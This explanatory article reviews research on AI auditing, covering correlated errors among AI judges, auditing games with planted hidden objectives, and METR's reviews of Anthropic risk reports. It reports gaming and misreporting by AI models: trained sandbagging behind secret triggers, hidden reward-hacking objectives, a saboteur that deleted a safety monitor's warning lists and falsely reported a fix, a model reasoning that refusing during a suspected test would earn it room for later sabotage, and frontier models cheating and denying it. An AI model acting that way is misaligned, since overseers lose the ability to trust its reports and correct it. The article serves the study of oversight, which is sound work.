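If adding one model helps little, a developer might add several more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct.

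Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent votes a panel is worth. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) votes. The average correlation here was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel, though a developer would need the right answers to identify that judge.

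The most important finding for auditing is that when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more correlated, and more sophisticated ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

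Models with different designs can also make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. They checked three language models' verdicts on 84 cases where one decision model, Jev, had made some of its most confident errors. The language models made the same error in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

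Some of these errors are debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked unwritten rules that the raters followed, and the second decision model was trained partly on labels written by an OpenAI model closely related to one of the judges. Even with these caveats, changing the design did not by itself produce new blind spots.

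Average correlations can also hide how often all the checkers make the same mistake. Suppose three checkers each review the same four dangerous patches. In one case, all three miss the first patch, and each also misses a different patch that the other two catch. In another, each pair of checkers misses one patch together, and all three catch the fourth. In both cases, each checker misses two patches and each pair shares one miss, so the correlations are identical. But only in the first case is there a patch that all three miss.

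Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and measures it in 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model based on every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small count. Since every model got these 17 problems wrong, they could not have been solved by voting among the models' answers or by any rule for choosing between them.

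### Whether accuracy matters more than diversity

One could argue that developers should use better models instead of looking for different ones. The results from Gorbett and colleagues partly support this, since almost all of the probes' reduction in false agreement came from their higher accuracy. But Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found that better models also make more similar mistakes, which counts against this argument.

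The formula can show how the two effects might combine, using invented correlations. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 10% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then 3.7% of false claims get past both. If a newer pair each wrongly accept only 5%, but with a correlation of 0.5, about 2.6% get past both. However, the second checker now catches about 48% of the first one's errors, down from 63%. Improving the models can therefore make the whole system safer while making a second opinion from another model less useful, though the real trade-off will depend on the task.

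Diversity helps when it doesn't reduce accuracy. In Chen's tests, when two combinations had equally good members, the one with less correlated errors did better. A developer choosing between two equally accurate checkers should probably take the one whose mistakes differ more from those of the system it will check. A less accurate checker is worth using only if its mistakes differ much more.

### From exam questions to safety failures

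Another reply is that mistakes on multiple-choice questions and true-or-false claims don't resemble safety failures. None of the correlations above comes from jailbreaks or planted vulnerabilities, so putting 0.26 or 0.36 into the formula doesn't give a reliable forecast for a security review.

Multiple-choice tests could overstate or understate how often models make the same mistakes. Exam writers often include wrong options designed to be tempting, which may make models look more alike than they are in ordinary work. But multiple choice can also hide shared ignorance, because when dozens of models choose among a few options, one of them may well pick the right answer by luck. Chen gave models graduate-level science questions without the options, and all the models failed on the same 12.7% of questions. A panel of five language models graded the answers, so the graders' shared errors may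 have affected this figure.

The programming experiments are closer to a security review, because the models had to write working code rather than choose from a set of options. The models' failures were still far from independent. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text written by another than when both judge claims from a fixed dataset.

Evidence from real attacks is a little more encouraging. In tests at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe complemented an external classifier better than a second external classifier did. This doesn't contradict the result from Gorbett and colleagues, who paired probes with other probes rather than with a different method. But an attacker who can try attacks against both checkers needs only one weakness that they share, even if their errors rarely overlap in ordinary use.

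### Human auditors and their AI tools

People learn differently from language models, so they may catch some of the errors that models share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings on all seven of their datasets with graded scales. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models.

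That estimate comes from simulated panels. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from those that 100 people had given, so the panels resemble strangers from a crowd more than auditors who trained together and follow the same checklist. Kohli also counted the majority label among the 100 as correct, so the method couldn't detect a mistake that most of them shared.

People share some mistakes. The most experienced real-time programmer in Knight and Leveson's study, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several of the same faults as other people's. The students and the AI agents both had trouble with the geometry in the specification. But Ron and colleagues didn't test the students' programs, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people and agents fail on the same inputs.

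None of these experiments tested auditors who use AI tools, but simple arithmetic suggests that how auditors use them matters. Suppose a developer's model has approved 50 dangerous patches. An auditor who reads all 50 and misses 10% lets 5 through. If the auditor instead reads only the patches that an AI tool flags, and the tool misses 25 of the 50, those 25 get through, along with two or three that the auditor misses among the rest. The auditor has then lost most of their independence, despite still being a person from another organisation.

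An auditor who reads everything and uses the tool only to suggest extra places to look avoids this problem, unless they read less carefully when the tool finds nothing. If there is too much code to read, the auditor could also read a random sample of what the tool passed and use the faults found there to estimate how many the tool missed. Before relying on a tool, the auditor could test it on vulnerabilities that the developer's model missed and count how many the tool also misses.

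## Experiments in which teams audit a model blind

Researchers can test an auditor's tool on known vulnerabilities to see how many it misses, and they can test a whole audit the same way. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed such games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, exploiting flaws in a scoring system to score well without doing the task properly. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the same people can't play again because they now know the answer.

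### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can play the same auditing game many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help work out what a model's activations represent. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, raising the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were important to its success. Both percentages may be too high, because the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent.

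Anthropic also built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour a researcher chooses. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

AuditBench tests agents on a wider range of flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method.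 This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. This is a generous standard, since a real auditor would have to follow up the wrong guesses too.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that identified the behaviour |
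|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
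| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most useful tools made the audited model write something other than its usual replies. For example, one model flattered Anthropic researchers, but chatting with it rarely revealed this. When the auditing agent got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

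The agent did no better than with ordinary chat when it was given the same techniques without the second model. It never tried having the model continue raw text in two thirds of the runs where it could. Some tools made the agent's results worse. The honesty tool often led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. One model's planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

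The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flaw. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned the flaw from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who had practised only on the first group would greatly overestimate their chance of finding the flaw in the second.

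### Models that hide what they can do

Developers often decide which safeguards a model needs by testing whether it can do dangerous things, such as hacking. If a model deliberately underperforms on these tests, which researchers call sandbagging, it could reach users with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

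One team prepared five models. Two imitated a much weaker model unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them features that might look suspicious. Marks and colleagues hadn't included decoys like these, so they couldn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms. Three or four auditors first spent 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them, then had another 80 in which they could.

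| Model | What it was | Auditors' probability of sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look like a large one | 95% | 95% |

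In the first phase, before training, the auditors classified only one of the five models, Oak, correctly. They were partly lucky, because they were most suspicious of its score on a set of reasoning puzzles, where it was performing at its full ability. They were also confident that Cedar was the only model safe to release. In the second phase, after training, they classified Cedar and Maple correctly but wrongly changed their minds about Oak, so they got two of the five right. Tossing a coin would get two or three right on average.

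Cedar was hard to catch because its mistakes looked natural. In one puzzle, Cedar had to count someone's musical instruments from a list that included five trombones and four chairs. With the trigger, it correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar noted that chairs aren't instruments but still counted the chairs as one item and the five trombones as another, and answered 8. A weak model could easily make the same mistake, so reading the transcript doesn't help much.

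Probes for signs of deception in a model's activations did better. They correctly flagged a sandbagging model on many tasks, but they also flagged harmless habits such as double negatives. The auditors couldn't tell which flags to trust, so they largely ignored the probes.

Training was the most effective method. Training on a single worked example of the right answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that test. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Yew or the hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would probably have cleared Yew and exposed Oak. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before measuring their abilities, to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they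 can detect it.

Some of the auditors' difficulties came from rules meant to imitate an outside evaluation. They weren't allowed to work out which public models the five had been built from, because they could then have compared the scores. A developer's own staff would already know what their model was built from.

### Finding saboteurs before release

Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

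Petri used about 700 starting instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts, either in total or per model. One researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly. Someone guessing at random would do that about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from a single game. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

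The automated part of the audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and wrote a summary, partly because the harmless versions also behaved oddly at times. The human auditor caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An outside reviewer who received only the summary would probably have missed those two.

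### How much access the auditors needed

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which they define to include permission to train the model further, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

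Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's activations encode whether a user is liberal or conservative. If they don't, the model can't be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This would be stronger evidence than any number of conversations, provided the auditor's tools are good enough to find the information if it is there. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are still imperfect.

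The sandbagging game supports their argument most clearly. Training exposed Cedar, while reading transcripts and trying different prompts did not. Anthropic's first auditing agent also needed more than black-box access, since it used interpretability tools and training data to find the hidden objective.

The other two experiments are less favourable. The auditor of the saboteurs relied on transcripts and didn't need the weights or the training data, though the transcripts included some of the models' written reasoning, which an outsider may not see. In AuditBench, the best tools needed only inputs and outputs. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

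This shows that white-box access is of little use to an auditor who can't interpret what it reveals. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their interpretability tools several times before an agent could use it, though a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might get more out of the tools. Black-box access may not be enough either, because even the best tool in AuditBench failed in 42% of runs.

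"Black-box access" can also mean different levels of access. The three best tools in AuditBench require an auditor to start the model's reply for it, have it write the user's messages, or remove the chat format. An ordinary chat window allows none of these, so an audit agreement that promises "black-box access" could rule out the methods that worked best. Casper and colleagues have good reason to ask auditors to publish what access they had and which methods they used, since the same model can pass or fail depending on both.

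### Planted flaws and real ones

The success rates above would apply to real audits only if planted flaws resembled the flaws models develop by accident. In some ways, planted flaws are probably easier to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its activations, while a flaw that emerges over months of ordinary training may be more spread out. The auditors also know that the researchers may have planted a flaw, and sometimes they know what kind to look for.

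In some ways, the auditing games may be harder than detecting sandbagging that a model chose itself. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal its plan in its reasoning. But the single worked example that restored Cedar and Oak's performance might not work on such a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* covers only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors, so it can't give a general detection rate.

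Audits of real models avoid this problem. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including one the company called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. But nobody has a complete list of the model's flaws, so the share that the agent found is unknown.

### Models that recognise a test

One of Anthropic's saboteur models received an order to release another AI model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, it considered that the order might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom to carry out sabotage later. It then correctly refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

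Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave better during a test than in ordinary use, or hide what it can do. It might also behave worse because it believes its actions won't have real consequences. But a model that can recognize a test won't necessarily do any of these things.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, it asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need or to be assessing the model. For example, a transcript scored 0.8 if four of five answers pointed to a test. The AUROC measures how well these scores separate test transcripts from real ones.

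The 12 models had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The best models from Google and OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored 0.87 and 0.83 respectively. The newest model from each of these three companies did better than its predecessors. The companies have since released more capable models, which can recognise tests at least as well if the trend has continued. In an earlier study, Needham and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work, but they used different transcripts and questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

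Small choices can distort these measurements. Every model was more likely to classify a real conversation as real if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, so a study's results may depend on which company's model its real conversations come from. Questions that worked well for one model could also understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

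Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness without asking the model. They can search its written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that rate rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Anthropic figures cited by Li and colleagues. This count is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also train a probe on the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six models, and in every one the probe told test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

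This weakens a common argument for black-box audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. That holds only if the system treats the auditor like any other user. White-box access partly solves this problem. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by altering the activations associated with being tested. An auditor could use this method to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on its belief that it is being tested.

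Developers' own tests have the same weakness, since a model can recognise an artificial situation whoever wrote it. But developers can make their tests more realistic by using records of real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having a new model write it instead. An outside auditor can do this with public conversations, but those may not reflect how a company's customers use its products.

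### Comparing developers

A developer's self-assessment usually can't show whether its model is safer than a competitor's, because companies use different tests. Companies can address this by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2025. A competitor has less reason to overlook a fault than the company that made the model, although it may be more lenient if it expects its own models to be tested in return.

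An outsider can also run the same tests on everyone's models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, lists rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

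The two Google models differ more from each other than Gemini 4 Neon does from the best model from either rival, so knowing who developed a model is little help in predicting how it will behave. Small flaws in the test could not easily explain differences this large. The low scores need more caution, because a model that recognises a scenario as a test might cheat less than it would in ordinary work.

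The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them would not admit it when asked, so asking models whether they cheated would be no substitute for watching them.

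## Developers' risk reports compared with outside reviews

A real model's flaws aren't known in advance, as they are in an auditing game, but one can compare its developer's conclusion with that of an outsider who saw much of the same evidence. Anthropic writes risk reports assessing how dangerous its own models are, and has let the non-profit evaluator METR review parts of them. METR lists five such reviews from October 2025 to November 2026.

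In at least the first three, METR split Anthropic's argument into claims. For each claim, it asked whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. METR calls an objection critical if it would probably change the main conclusion, and significant if it makes part of the argument uncertain but does not change that conclusion.

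### Two reports on sabotage

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman and colleagues judged the risk of sabotage to be very low but not negligible. They used "sabotage" to mean that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, it might hide backdoors in code or corrupt its successor's training data.

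They argued that the models were too unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work. They also argued that the models couldn't reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR read the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests. It interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

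METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, so people reading its written reasoning would miss it. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

METR also rejected Anthropic's argument that the model's weakness to prompt injection and jailbreaks was a sign that it couldn't carry out complicated plans. METR answered that this weakness has little to do with the ability to carry out such plans. Davies later found only a weak link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which supports METR's view.

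An earlier, unpublished version of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version raised 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had resolved many of the problems by revising its report and had answered others in conversation or in writing. Readers who compare only the two published documents will therefore underestimate how much METR found to criticise.

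In early 2026, Anthropic again judged the risk very low but not negligible, this time for a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its argument relied less than before on the model being unreliable. Two of its four main claims were that its alignment assessment, which tests for misaligned goals, had found no evidence of dangerous ones, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.

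In their March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR's evaluators accepted the report's verdict but had more doubts about its argument. They agreed or mostly agreed with 14 of the 15 claims they rated, but found significant problems in the reasoning behind 7 of them. The one claim they wouldn't endorse was that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals. The model could probably tell that many of the tests were artificial, and Anthropic's assessment had missed some known cases of misbehaviour, none of them severe, so it might have missed others.

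That review covers a revised draft of Anthropic's report. METR recommends its review of the original February draft to readers, because that one covers the report as Anthropic first supplied it. The main criticism is the same in both reviews.

METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic couldn't have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

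### Models that help to evaluate themselves

In one experiment, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 would report on itself. It had the model monitor another copy of Opus 4.6 and gave it the chance to overlook the copy's bad behaviour. Anthropic observed nothing concerning, but it ran few trials and relied largely on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade them.

Using the older Opus 4.5 as the grader avoids having Opus 4.6 grade its own conduct, but Opus 4.5 may miss the same problems. Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because its training and capabilities were so similar to those of Opus 4.5. Greater similarity strengthens that argument but makes Opus 4.5 a less independent grader. METR thought the differences between the models might well be large enough to weaken Anthropic's argument.

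METR also learned about flaws in Anthropic's experiments that the public report didn't mention. Anthropic had used an automatic scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff did a basic check of those tasks by hand, which reassured METR. In another test, Opus 4.6 had been unusually good at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that this experiment had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

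### A survey of 16 employees

In May 2026, METR published the next review, which covered a different risk. An AI model that could do research and development (R&D) without people might speed up dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe this way was very low. Opus 4.6 already scored near the top on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company could no longer use them to rule much out and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

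The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered an estimate of 49% as well as one of 0.1%. Even 16 votes for that answer would therefore have been weak support for a "very low" risk.

Eleven people chose that option at first, and five answered differently. Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR called it a significant issue that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic could accurately have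 reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

The follow-up could also have biased the result even if everyone was honest, because Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other eleven had misunderstood the question and so understated the risk, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

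METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticised the wording of the staff survey. The opening line told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, one of Anthropic's risk levels. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, based on its earlier experiments on software developers, that people can judge how AI affects their own work.

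METR objected to the argument itself as well, because Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation of AI research, and partial automation could cause the same harm. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even with humans still choosing the direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, although it thought the assumption was probably right.

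METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

The review took two months, from its official start on March 6 to its publication on May 8. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. A slow review gives outsiders time to see how a model behaves in public, but the developer may be making decisions about a different model by the time the review is finished.

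### The August 2026 report and a review with a veto

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2, which it had no plans to sell.

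The Next Web considered another disclosure more serious. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons hadn't run on a large body of contractor chats. The developer published this damaging fact about its own safeguards, which is evidence in favour of self-assessment. METR's two reviews of the August report covered other sections, on misalignment and automated research.

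In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but didn't change any conclusions.

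An unused veto can still affect what the public learns. Reviewers may soften a criticism because they expect the company to object, and if a company blocks the one unfavourable review out of five, readers see only the four favourable ones. Anthropic held a similar veto over the May review but had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could at least have asked why if it had never appeared.

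The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so.

### Whether research had doubled in speed

The August report also revisited automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's public claim that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

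*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with a private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic says that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It suggested that calling this roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two.

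The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But a reader would probably take "not yet" to mean that the figure was still some way below 2. The gap of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate, and Anthropic admitted only in the version outsiders couldn't read that it might already be past 2.

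The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress as a warning sign. Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises the policy's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

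In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is the clearest case in the series of an outsider disagreeing with the developer about something that could affect a decision. METR might not have noticed the problem if it had seen only the public report.

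### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based that review partly on a much larger investigation, which it published on the same day. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees there and examined benchmark scores, computing use, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

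The benchmark scores covered models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR placed each of these on a timeline by the date it became available to most of the company's employees. An outsider who tracks only public launches would miss these models, even though they may already be helping to build the next one. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests for information.

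Most of the METR team concluded that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the main figures as multiples of the earlier rate, except the last row, which compares staff working with and without AI.

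| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Anthropic's index scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Employees' estimates of how much faster they work with AI | About 12 |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to treat the difficulty of the tasks. METR found that most other ways of analysing the scores fit the data about equally well, so the wider range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the benchmarks can establish. That range runs from almost no change in Anthropic's pace of progress to nearly three years of progress in one year.

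Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also relatively slow, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who saw only the public models could reasonably have argued for a one-off jump.

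METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but stressed that this was very uncertain and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that messier real-world work may have improved at a different rate. News reports could omit this qualification, as when AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

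### What employees thought about their own speed

Employees estimated in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the estimates as very loose evidence.

Cotra argues that a figure of 12 is compatible with an overall speed-up of 2. Progress in AI comes from better methods as well as more computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power normally contributes 4 points of progress a year and better methods contribute 6, for a total of 10. If total progress doubles to 20 while the contribution from computing power stays at 4, better methods must contribute 16, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

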